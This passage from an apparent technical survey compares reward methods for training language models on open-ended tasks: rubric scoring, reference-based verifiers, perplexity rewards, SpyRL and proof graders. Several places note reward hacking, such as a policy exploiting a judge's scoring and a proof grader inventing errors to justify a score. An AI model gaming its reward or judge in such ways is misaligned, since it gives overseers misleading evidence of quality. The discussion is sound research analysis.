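| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Adding a reference answer to the direct score gained 7.8 points, adding a rubric gained 8.1, and adding both gained 12.0. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly beats the reference-based score, but the gap is only 0.3 points. For tasks without reference answers, the relevant comparison is between 32.0% with a rubric and 23.9% with the direct score alone, which is a considerable gain.

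GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench results, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This is less of a concern for the GPQA result because those questions have reference answers.

Rubrics also made the judges more accurate. The team took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and had a model write a worse version of each. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most.

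### Weights, gates and dependencies

The main weakness of a weighted sum is that easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, as they do in Answer C. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a policy can learn to exploit this. Raising the weight on the deadline would help, but another combination of minor criteria might still outweigh it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate, which is stricter. The reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. If the deadline were marked as essential, C would get 0 and B would keep its 7/12. The drawback is that every response to a hard prompt may fail the gate, and GRPO can't learn from a group of responses whose rewards are all zero.

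C also earned 3 points for applying an incorrect deadline. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses such cases by building a graph of which criteria depend on which, then adjusting the judge's scores to fit the graph before adding them up. In the example, failing the first criterion would reduce the credit for the second.

Designers also have to decide how to score mistakes. Gunjal's team words these criteria positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so a response earns points for avoiding the mistake. A blank reply could earn some of those points because it avoids most mistakes. Designers can instead use a negative weight, which subtracts points only when the response makes the mistake.

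*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. Many systems score a criterion by the judge's confidence, measured as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Suppose this score averages +12 for letters that state the deadline and −12 for letters that don't, but only +3 for polite letters and −3 for impolite ones. If both criteria have a weight of 1, stating the deadline raises the total by 24 on average and politeness raises it by 6, so the deadline counts four times as much. In general, a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the average scores of answers that meet it and answers that don't.

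Fan and colleagues tried to fix this by using the true labels to rescale the scores so that every gap was the same, but the rankings got worse. On one dataset, the share of response groups that the rubric ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. Limiting how far any one criterion can separate two responses worked better. When they used this method as a GRPO reward, it gave the best writing score of the methods they compared.

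The evidence that careful weighting helps is weak. When Gunjal's team removed the importance labels from its rubrics, the HealthBench score was 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Using only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. Having enough criteria seems to have mattered more than labeling their importance.

### Where the criteria come from

A designer can write one rubric for a whole domain or a new one for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tested a general rubric with four criteria, which were correctness, completeness, concision and helpfulness. It did worse than prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues got a different result for health advice by gradually introducing 13 general criteria during training (*Rubric Curriculum RL*, 2026). Their method improved a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by 14.6%,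 compared with 13.5% for prompt-specific rubrics. On the part of HealthBench whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, their method's gain was 25.4%, compared with 10.5% for prompt-specific rubrics.

These findings are compatible. The four criteria would suit almost any question, while Motwani's team drew its 13 from HealthBench's own grading rubrics and so knew what earns points on the test. A designer who understands a domain that well may not need a rubric for each prompt. How the trainer uses the criteria also matters, since a baseline that kept one fixed rubric throughout gained only 8.3%.

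Models can write rubrics about as well as experts by some measures and much worse by others. In Gunjal's experiment, training on model-written rubrics worked slightly better than training on human ones when the model writing them had a reference answer. Without one, results ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared rubrics by three models with a version people had revised. The scoring patterns were similar, but the revised rubric was generally stricter, which suggests models tend to write criteria that are too permissive or too vague.

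Generated rubrics do less well when compared directly with expert rubrics. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a rubric writer that is given only the instruction. They reasoned that criteria derived from sample responses overlook whatever all the samples get right or wrong. Its rubrics covered 31% of the experts' criteria for chat prompts and 47% for prompts with detailed instructions, which was better than two earlier systems.

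Liu and Wang then trained the rubric writer further by rewarding rubrics that led the judge to choose the response people preferred. Average accuracy at predicting preferences rose by one point, but coverage of the experts' criteria fell to 27% and 39%. The rubric writer had replaced firm requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy. It received no reward when two responses tied, and graded qualities break ties more often than yes-or-no requirements do.

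Criteria can also come from existing expert work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a rubric writer to find criteria that separate expert human writing from the policy's current output, then trains the policy on those criteria. The aim is to repeat this until the rubric no longer separates the two. This produced large gains in academic writing, story continuation and Wikipedia sections. The method needs a supply of good stories, but nobody has to list what makes them good. The paper warns that the learned rubrics may remain biased toward their own model.

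### Yes-or-no criteria and partial credit

A rubric can give a response partial credit for meeting some of the criteria or for partly meeting a single criterion. The first kind helps GRPO when no response to a prompt meets every criterion, because the responses can still differ in how many they meet, which gives GRPO a way to rank them.

Graded scores for a single criterion make finer distinctions than yes-or-no verdicts but are less dependable. *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models to write, has the judge score each criterion in whole points up to a set maximum, then divides the total by the sum of the maxima. In Fan's experiments, replacing the judge's continuous scores with yes-or-no verdicts cut the share of fully correct rankings from 75.3% to 31.4%, and such verdicts produce many ties. But StepFun's "partly satisfied" marks often conflicted with experts' preferences. As a compromise,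 Shan and Shao suggest describing several levels of performance for each criterion.

### Checklists against a single verdict

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of splitting a judgment into parts. The researchers used instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden term, but hid the program's results during training. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, a judge answered each item, and the reward was the share of items the response met. The researchers then scored the trained policy with exact checks on IFEval, a test with 541 such prompts.

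In one example from Dash and colleagues, a user asks for two mystery novels in a numbered list, with authors, a reason for each and a set closing phrase. They give a complete response 1.0, one that omits the authors 0.8, and one that only states a preference for science fiction 0.0. The 0.8 helps the policy learn, but it also rewards an answer that leaves out something the user asked for.

Averaging several verdicts reduces noise. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of up to 0.25, while the average of K independent verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K), or about 0.04 for six items. Averaging helps less if the judge makes related mistakes on different items, and it doesn't correct a judge that approves too much. Dash and colleagues prove that the checklist gives a more accurate update when this reduction in noise outweighs the error from rewarding incomplete answers.

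They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 73.9% on IFEval at the start.

| Judge | Checklist | Single verdict on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 85.6% |

The checklist helped with the weaker judge and made almost no difference with the stronger one. The 20-billion-parameter judge accepted only 48% of correct responses as a whole but 87% of their individual items. The 48% somewhat understates the accuracy of the single verdict, because a judge reading the whole response may also reject it for a flaw that the program doesn't test, such as a book in the wrong genre. The comparison also mixes the effect of judging items separately with the effect of giving partial credit, since the single verdict was pass or fail. Rating the whole response from 1 to 10 might have closed some of the gap.

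The source of the checklist mattered as much as the judge. The next scores come from an earlier point in training.

| Checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the starting policy | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The prompt's true requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Training on the program's exact checks reached 87.2% at the same point, so with the true requirements as the checklist, an imperfect judge lowered the score by only one or two points. When the starting policy was the judge for DeepSeek-R1's checklists, its score didn't improve, so splitting up the task doesn't make up for a judge that is too weak.

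These instructions divide easily into separate requirements, but Dash and colleagues note that more subjective tasks may not. They tested only one policy size and one kind of task.

### Judges that run code

Some criteria are hard to judge by reading but easy to check with code. One prompt in Liu and Wang's tests asks for a response in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Of the two responses being compared, one had 16 and the other had 13. Their judge, ReVeR, counted the letters with a line of Python and chose the right response in all six runs. An earlier judge that could only read the responses chose the wrong one every time, although its rubric contained the same criterion.

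ReVeR separates hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, from principles, which it meets to some degree. The judge decides which criteria need code and scores the rest by reading. The reward is

S = (hard rules met) + (average principle score) / 101

Principle scores run from 0 to 100, so the second term is always below 1, and good style can't make up for a broken rule. A response that meets three hard rules and averages 20 on the principles scores 3.20, while one that meets two and has perfect principle scores gets 2.99. But the formula treats all hard rules alike, so a response that meets two minor rules scores higher than one that meets only a critical rule.

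Liu and Wang compared several rewards by using each to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy's average score on tests of instruction following and chat rose from 53.9 to 56.6 with ReVeR's first rubric writer and to 57.4 with the further-trained one. Training with two earlier rubric judges, each twice the size of ReVeR, resulted in averages of 55.1 and 51.8. Most of the improvement with ReVeR was in instruction following. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, the policy trained with the first version scored 52.5, about the same as before training.

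This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of running code, because ReVeR also differs from the other judges in how it writes rubrics and in grading each response alone. Access to Python isn't enough to reach ReVeR's accuracy, since the model it started from used the same procedure, including Python, and picked the preferred response 57.0% of the time on average, compared with 68.1% after training.

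### Introducing criteria gradually

Code can't check whether a story has a convincing plot. *Rubric Curriculum RL* applies rubrics to tasks like this without reference answers, human labels or a stronger judge. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy, on the theory that a model can recognize a better story than it can write.

The method has the judge compare every pair of rollouts on each criterion, and a rollout's score on that criterion is the share of the other rollouts it beats. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. For example, with three criteria, a story that beats six of the seven others on the newest criterion, three on one earlier criterion and four on the other earns 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 4/7, or about 0.68.

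Motwani and colleagues chose the interval between new criteria after training policies on one criterion each. Each policy kept improving on its criterion, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point changes the target before the policy overfits to the old one.

They tested the two changes separately on a 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's.

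| Criteria | Absolute scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Added gradually | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain in fiction came from comparing stories instead of scoring them one at a time. In health advice, most of it came from the gradual schedule, which brought gains of 13.4% with absolute scores and 14.6% with comparisons. The researchers' explanation is that a judge can score a criterion such as "lists all side effects" without seeing a second response, while the quality of a plot is easier to judge by comparison. The order of the criteria doesn't seem to need careful planning, since two random orders scored 79.6% and 81.0%, both better than the original order.

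Comparing every pair is expensive. With eight rollouts and 13 criteria, each prompt requires at least 364 comparisons.

Three professional annotators also compared the trained model's stories with the starting model's and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. They didn't read stories from a model trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that the new method beats fixed rubrics in fiction comes only from model judges.

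## Making an open-ended task checkable with reference answers or a changed task

Rubrics replace the answer check with many separate judgments. Other methods keep a single outcome reward, as in mathematics, and need something to check the response against. Most require a known good answer for every training prompt, but a few change the task so that its result can be checked.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

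Simple matching rules can't check many exam questions. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. Across other subjects, the share was 45.4%.

They use a language model as the verifier instead. It reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, then outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The soft version of the reward is the probability that the verifier assigns to a match. Because the verifier reads only the last line of the response, it would accept solution B from the earlier fraction example.

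Comparing a response with a reference answer is much easier than judging it without one. When GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model each graded responses against references, their agreement was above 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The training questions came from school mathematics and from college exams in at least 48 subjects. The exams were multiple-choice, but Su and colleagues removed the options so that the policy had to write the answer. To save computation, they trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 verdicts from the larger Qwen model. They then compared the verifier with a rule that searches the response for the reference answer.

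| Training questions | Rule, mathematics | Verifier, mathematics | Rule, college subjects | Verifier, college subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

More data eventually made the policies trained with rules worse, while those trained with the verifier kept improving. Soft scores helped less consistently. They added 3.9 and 1.9 points on the college questions with two training algorithms and nothing with a third, and they did not help in mathematics.

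The Qwen model used to train the verifier also graded the tests, so some of the improvement may reflect how that model grades. The 2026 version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge* reports that the method also works with reference answers from web users and other language models. But this kind of verifier needs questions with a definite answer, even if the policy can word it freely. The experiments do not show whether the training improves essays or stories.

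### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A verifier takes up memory during training, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, a method that doesn't use a verifier. The policy writes its reasoning, the trainer inserts the reference answer after it, and the reward is the probability the policy assigns to that answer.

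The method follows from the ordinary objective. Suppose the policy reads question x, writes reasoning z and then answer y, and earns 1 if y is identical to the reference y\*. Its expected reward is

J = E_z [ Σ_y π(y | x, z) · 1{y = y\*} ] = E_z [ π(y\* | x, z) ]

The indicator 1{y = y\*} is 1 for the reference and 0 for every other answer, so only the reference's term remains in the sum. If exactly one string is correct, rewarding its probability is the same, on average, as sampling an answer and checking it.

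VeriFree removes the randomness that comes from sampling an answer. If the model has a 30% chance of writing the reference answer after some reasoning, checking its sampled answer gives a reward of 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that this never increases the variance of the update. Like step scores, VeriFree can also distinguish between rollouts that all end in wrong answers.

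With R = π(y\* | x, z), the update for one attempt is

R · [ ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y\* | x, z) ]

The first term reinforces reasoning that makes the reference likely, and the second trains the policy to write the reference after that reasoning. Multiplying the second term by R keeps its update small when the reasoning makes the reference unlikely. If the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the reference answer is 6, training the policy to write 6 anyway would teach it to ignore its own reasoning. In practice, the trainer also subtracts a baseline from the reward in the first term.

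The training set had about 61,000 web questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a trained verifier supplied the reward. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree roughly matches a small verifier without having to run one. Its tests used multiple-choice and mathematics questions, so they do not measure free writing either.

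### A lower bound for longer answers

The probability of a long answer is too small to be a useful reward. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token reference a probability of 0.70, the whole reference has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. At 0.72 per token, it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹. VeriFree's reward would be practically zero in both cases, but the natural logarithms of the two probabilities are about −71 and −66, which are easy to tell apart.

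Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use logarithms in a method called JEPO. They want to raise the log-probability of the reference a\*, taking into account every line of reasoning c that the policy might write. Samples do not give an unbiased estimate of that quantity's gradient, so they use Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

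log π(a\* | x) = log E_c [ π(a\* | x, c) ] ≥ E_c [ log π(a\* | x, c) ]

Training raises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the left. For example, suppose the policy has two equally likely lines of reasoning, and the reference answer has probability 0.5 after one and 0.005 after the other. The left-hand side is log 0.2525, or −1.38, while the bound is the average of −0.69 and −5.30, or −3.00. The bound is low because one bad line of reasoning greatly lowers the average of the logs.

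Averaging the probabilities of n samples before taking the logarithm brings the bound closer to the true value:

E [ log( (1/n) · Σᵢ π(a\* | x, cᵢ) ) ]

In the example, using two samples raises the bound from −3.00 to −2.19. Tang and colleagues found that the version with four samples also trained better policies.

JEPO's update has the same two parts as VeriFree's, but its single-sample version gives the supervised part full weight no matter how poor the reasoning is. On short-answer problems, Tang and colleagues had to make that weight very small because the policy otherwise tended to memorize answers. The multi-sample version partly corrects this by giving more weight to reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely.

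On MATH, JEPO's test accuracy was similar to that of reinforcement learning with a mathematical answer checker. The team then used about 22,000 problems from Numina, where the checker could not handle at least 40% of the answers. When the checker alone scored the answers, JEPO improved more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning. It did better when a judge model could also accept equivalent answers, especially on the problems that the checker could not handle. A combined method, which used the checker's rewards if any rollout passed and JEPO otherwise, worked well on both measures. VeriGate uses a similar switch. For written proofs, the team measured only how likely the reference proofs became, not whether the policy's own proofs were correct.

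### The effect of many valid wordings

Both derivations treat one string as the only correct answer. Suppose the reference answer to a problem is written as 8/5. The probabilities below are invented.

| | After reasoning A | After reasoning B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes "8/5" | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Policy writes "1.6" | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Policy writes a wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Expected reward from a good checker | 0.90 | 0.30 |
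| Reward from the reference's probability | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The checker ranks A higher, but the reference's probability ranks B higher. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable answers would fix this, but Tang and colleagues note that listing them is usually impractical or impossible. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), VeriFree avoids a model verifier's false acceptances but shares exact matching's problem of false rejections.

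The damage seems small for short answers. When Zhou's team added equivalent answers to a mathematics training set, results improved only slightly. But the damage grows with the length of the answer. If a reply has 20 sentences and each has three equally good phrasings, there are about 3.5 billion equally good replies. A policy that always got the content right and used each phrasing equally often would give the reference a probability of about one in 3.5 billion. Differences in reward between rollouts would then partly reflect how well each one predicts the reference's wording, which adds noise to the signal about content.

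In the Numina experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning made the policy more accurate without making the reference answers more likely, so a reward based on their likelihood would not have reflected the improvement.

*RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens instead of multiplying them, which removes the length limit. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on general questions this score ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for a rule. The score still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

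### Perplexity rewards for writing

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a lower perplexity means the text is more probable under the model. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses perplexity instead of a judge to train models to write. Its reward has two parts, both of which depend on a reference response.

The first part counts useful reflections. A step in the reasoning counts if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and the reference becomes more probable after it. The reward levels off as the count grows, which discourages endless reflection. For the second part, the trainer ranks the rollouts in the group by how probable the reference is after each complete rollout. A rollout scores 0.8 if the reference is more probable after it than after 12 of the 15 others.

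Ranking avoids the tiny probabilities of long texts, but a good response in a different style from the reference may still rank low. The policy also trained on 20,000 reasoning traces written by a larger model before any reinforcement learning. After both stages, Llama-3.1-8B's average score over writing tests and one mathematics test rose from 18.47 to 40.97. This result does not show how much of the gain came from the perplexity reward, and language models graded the writing.

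### Checking parts of a reference

A good reply doesn't have to copy everything in a long reference answer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLVRR, a method that extracts the parts of the reference that matter and checks the reply against only those. It averages a content reward and a style reward.

For content, a language model lists the key points that a reply must cover and picks keywords for each from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the text. During training, a program finds them in the rollout and computes, for each key point,

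score = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts. Suppose the reference answer about the tenant's deposit has the keywords "deposit, 30 days, itemized list", and a rollout has "deposit, itemized list, 30 days, deposit". The longest shared series has two keywords and the longer list has four, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Checking only whether the reference keywords appear would give a full score.

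To check style, a language model writes short Python tests of features such as length and formatting, with a weight for each. No judge or reward model runs during training, and computing the rewards made each step only 0.71% slower than assigning random rewards.

The team used 10,000 open-ended instructions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the references. The table gives averages over five tests of chat and instruction following.

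| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Imitating references for 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Scalar preference model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Imitating references for 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 |
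| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Training with random rewards gained only about one point, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the large improvements. RLPR did little better than imitating the references, as expected if long references give it a weak signal. RLVRR's lead over imitation trained on ten times as many prompts is small, but it also holds on IFEval, where a program checks the results (37.7% to 35.9% for the smaller model). This makes it less likely that RLVRR merely learned a style that language-model judges score highly.

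The order of the keywords was essential. When the team rewarded only the share of keywords present, the policy wrote very long replies to include more of them, and the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell to 17.8. Using one reference per prompt instead of three lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

RLVRR trains directly on free-form replies, so it does not depend on skill carrying over from another task. But it assumes that a good reply shares its main terms with the reference answer, which is reasonable for an explanation of deposit law but much less so for a poem.

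### Choosing the better of two responses

Changing the task avoids the need for a reference answer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, show the policy a prompt with two responses in random order. The policy reasons about them and picks A or B as the better response, and a program checks the choice against a stored preference.

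The check is exact, but the stored label is still somebody's preference. The roughly 20,000 questions came from the kind of comparisons used to train scalar preference models, so any bias toward length or flattery in those comparisons carries over into the labels. A policy can also guess correctly half the time, and each correct guess reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

Training only on these questions made the policy's responses very short, so the team added ordinary training with a reward model on about 1,000 writing and chat prompts, with a weight of 0.1. The baseline used the reward model on the full set of 20,000 prompts. Scores are averages over seven tests of chat, creative writing and instruction following.

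| Starting model | Before training | Reward model only | Mostly multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

Practice at judging carried over to writing for the first two models, which reason at length before they answer. On one creative-writing test, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 75.65 after multiple-choice training, compared with 69.52 after training with the reward model. The benefit was only 0.50 points for the third model, which does not reason at length.

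The preference labels alone do not explain the result, since the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model reached only 33.77 when trained on the same pairs with DPO. But it is unclear how much the 1,000 reward-model prompts contributed, because the main comparisons do not include a policy trained on those prompts alone.

### A game with a hidden fact

A trainer can also create a fact to check. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this in *From RLVR to RLSVR* with SpyRL, which is based on the party game *Who Is the Spy?*. Five players, all run by language models that start from the same base model, receive a document to summarize or a prompt for a story. One of them, the spy, gets a copy with 20% of the text masked. Each player writes a summary or story, reads the others' and votes on who had the masked copy.

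The program knows who the spy is, so it can reward each correct vote with 1 and each wrong one with 0. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive:

spy's reward = −β(m_spy − m̄)

other writer's reward = (β/4)(m_spy − m̄) − λ(m − m̄)

Here m is the number of votes a writer receives, m̄ is the average for the four ordinary writers, and β and λ are weights. Suppose both weights are 1, the spy gets three votes, and two ordinary writers get one each. Then m̄ is 0.5 and the spy's reward is −2.5. An ordinary writer with one vote gets 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125, and one with no votes gets 1.125. The five rewards add up to zero. The trainer then compares each player's reward with the usual reward for its role, so a spy can earn credit for writing well from a damaged copy.

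Only the voters' reward is verifiable in the usual sense. An ordinary writer who attracts unfair votes loses reward, and no program corrects the mistake. The writers' reward therefore depends on a judge, though one trained on a known fact instead of on human preferences. In 100 games each of summarizing and story writing, players with more votes tended to rank lower when GPT-4o judged quality.

The training data consisted of government reports to summarize and prompts for writing stories, without reference answers or preference labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained 8-billion-parameter model's output beat the untrained model's in 75.4% of comparisons on summaries and 77.3% on creative writing. Ten doctoral students also ranked stories without knowing which model wrote them. They placed the trained 4-billion-parameter model above the model it was trained from on 80% of prompts from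 one collection and 85% from another.

Wang and colleagues also compared SpyRL with rubric rewards. On the two collections, its stories won 59.3% and 56.2% of comparisons against a policy trained with a 27-billion-parameter judge, and 48.9% and 48.2% against one trained with GPT-4o as the judge. SpyRL therefore did about as well as training with the GPT-4o judge, without the roughly $900 that judge cost to run.

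Skill carried over between similar tasks but not from mathematics. The policy trained on summaries beat the untrained model in 59.1% of creative-writing comparisons, and the one trained on stories won 51.8% to 56.1% of comparisons on summaries. A version trained on a mathematical form of the game, in which players wrote and solved problems, got worse at creative writing, winning 40.9% of comparisons.

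In the mathematical version of the game, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 68.2% to 79.5% when both halves were trained together. It reached only 72.3% when the voters stayed fixed and 69.2% when only the voters were trained. Training only on judging therefore added little here, unlike in the multiple-choice experiments, although those measured writing and used models that already reasoned at length.

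The game also favors qualities that suffer when information is missing. A summary that omits a finding reveals the spy, but a dull sentence does not necessarily do so, so votes may be a weaker measure of style than of completeness.

### The knowledge each method needs

| Method | What trainers need beforehand | Source of the reward | Evidence on free writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model verifier | Reference answers to questions with a definite answer | A model compares the final line with the reference | None from the exam-question tests |
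| VeriFree | Short reference answers with few valid wordings | Probability of the reference | None from the multiple-choice and mathematics tests |
| JEPO | Reference answers, short or long | Log-probability of the reference | None from the mathematics tests |
| OPERA | Reference responses and sample reasoning | Changes and ranks in the reference's probability | Higher scores from model judges after two training stages |
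| RLVRR | Reference responses, with keywords and style tests drawn from them | A program checks the keywords and style | Better chat and instruction following |
| Multiple-choice reformulation | Pairs with the better response marked, plus a reward model | A program checks the choice, and the reward model scores a few prompts | Clear gains for two reasoning models, little for another model |
| SpyRL | Source texts and a way to remove relevant information | Votes by players who train to find the spy | Preferred by GPT-4o and by human raters |

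## Scoring steps when the result cannot be checked automatically

If a task has no reference answer, hidden fact or program to test the result, a step score has to be based on a judgment that the step is sound, or on written rules for good work, rather than on the chance of reaching a known answer. How reliable that judgment is depends on the task.

### Grading written proofs

Checking the last line of a proof can't show whether the proof is correct, because every attempt to prove a theorem ends with the theorem. JEPO rewards the probability of a reference proof, but this hasn't been shown to make a policy's own proofs correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to grade proofs without a reference solution.

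The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists the errors it finds and then gives one of three scores. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap gets 0. To train it, the team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If the grader gives a score of s′ and the mathematician gave s, the grader's reward is

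1 − |s′ − s|

provided that it follows the required format.

The grader can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing an error to justify it. The team therefore trained a reviewer, another model that reads the grader's report and judges whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. Mathematicians supplied its training marks too. The team then multiplied the grader's reward by the reviewer's mark, so a correct score with an invented error could earn nothing. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate. But the reviewer measured that quality, so some of the rise may come from the grader learning to satisfy the reviewer.

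The policy that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Before this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found errors. Its reward is

R = 0.76 · (proof's score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of self-score) · (reviewer's mark)

where the accuracy of the self-score is again 1 minus the distance from the grader's score. The table gives the highest reward possible in each case, with a reviewer's mark of 1.

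| Grader's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure earns more reward than hiding it, but a correct proof earns far more than either. The policy therefore earns the most reward by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the grader needs new training data. Shao's team automated most of this labeling. The grader writes many reports on each new proof, and the reviewer checks each report that claims an error several times. If the reviewer confirms enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported error, the proof gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to mathematicians. The method works because confirming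 a reported error is easier than finding one. It replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure.

Mathematicians marked the final model's contest proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It reached these scores through extensive search, starting with 64 proofs of each problem, grading each one 64 times, and revising the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The contest results are good evidence that a trained grader can guide a model to rigorous proofs, but they don't show how much the reviewer contributed, because the experiments include no policy trained without it. In a separate test on 91 easier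 problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with single attempts, but DeepSeek's own grader marked the proofs.

The grader has to examine every step, but it returns one number for the whole proof. The method is therefore closer to an ORM than to a PRM, although the outcome it scores is whether all the steps are sound.

### Proofs that a program can check

Proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, don't need a learned grader because a program checks every step. That program would reject the move from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 7 in solution B, however convincing the surrounding text.

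The hard part is translating the proof into Lean. The theorem also needs a formal statement, and Lean can't check whether that statement means what its author intended. Passing Lean's check shows only that a step is valid. A true but useless step passes as easily as the key idea of the proof, so rewarding progress still requires a measure of value or advantage.

Formal and informal methods had reached similar results by late 2025. Shao's team notes that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems. They expect better informal reasoning to help formal provers, since a good proof sketch makes the formal proof easier to find. Neither Lean nor a sketch helps with the tenant's letter, because no formal language can express whether the letter is helpful.

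### Grading an agent's searches by written principles

A search agent's steps can be hard to check even when its final answer is easy to check, because a sensible query may still find nothing. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Principle Process Reward to grade each search turn by written principles. The grader, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,000 search logs, picks the principles relevant to each turn from a fixed list covering qualities such as formatting, correctness and relevance. It scores the turn on each principle and divides the total by the maximum possible total to get a process score p between 0 and 1.

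The trainer combines p with the outcome o, which is 1 if the agent's final answer matches the stored answer exactly and 0 if it doesn't:

r = p + o − 1

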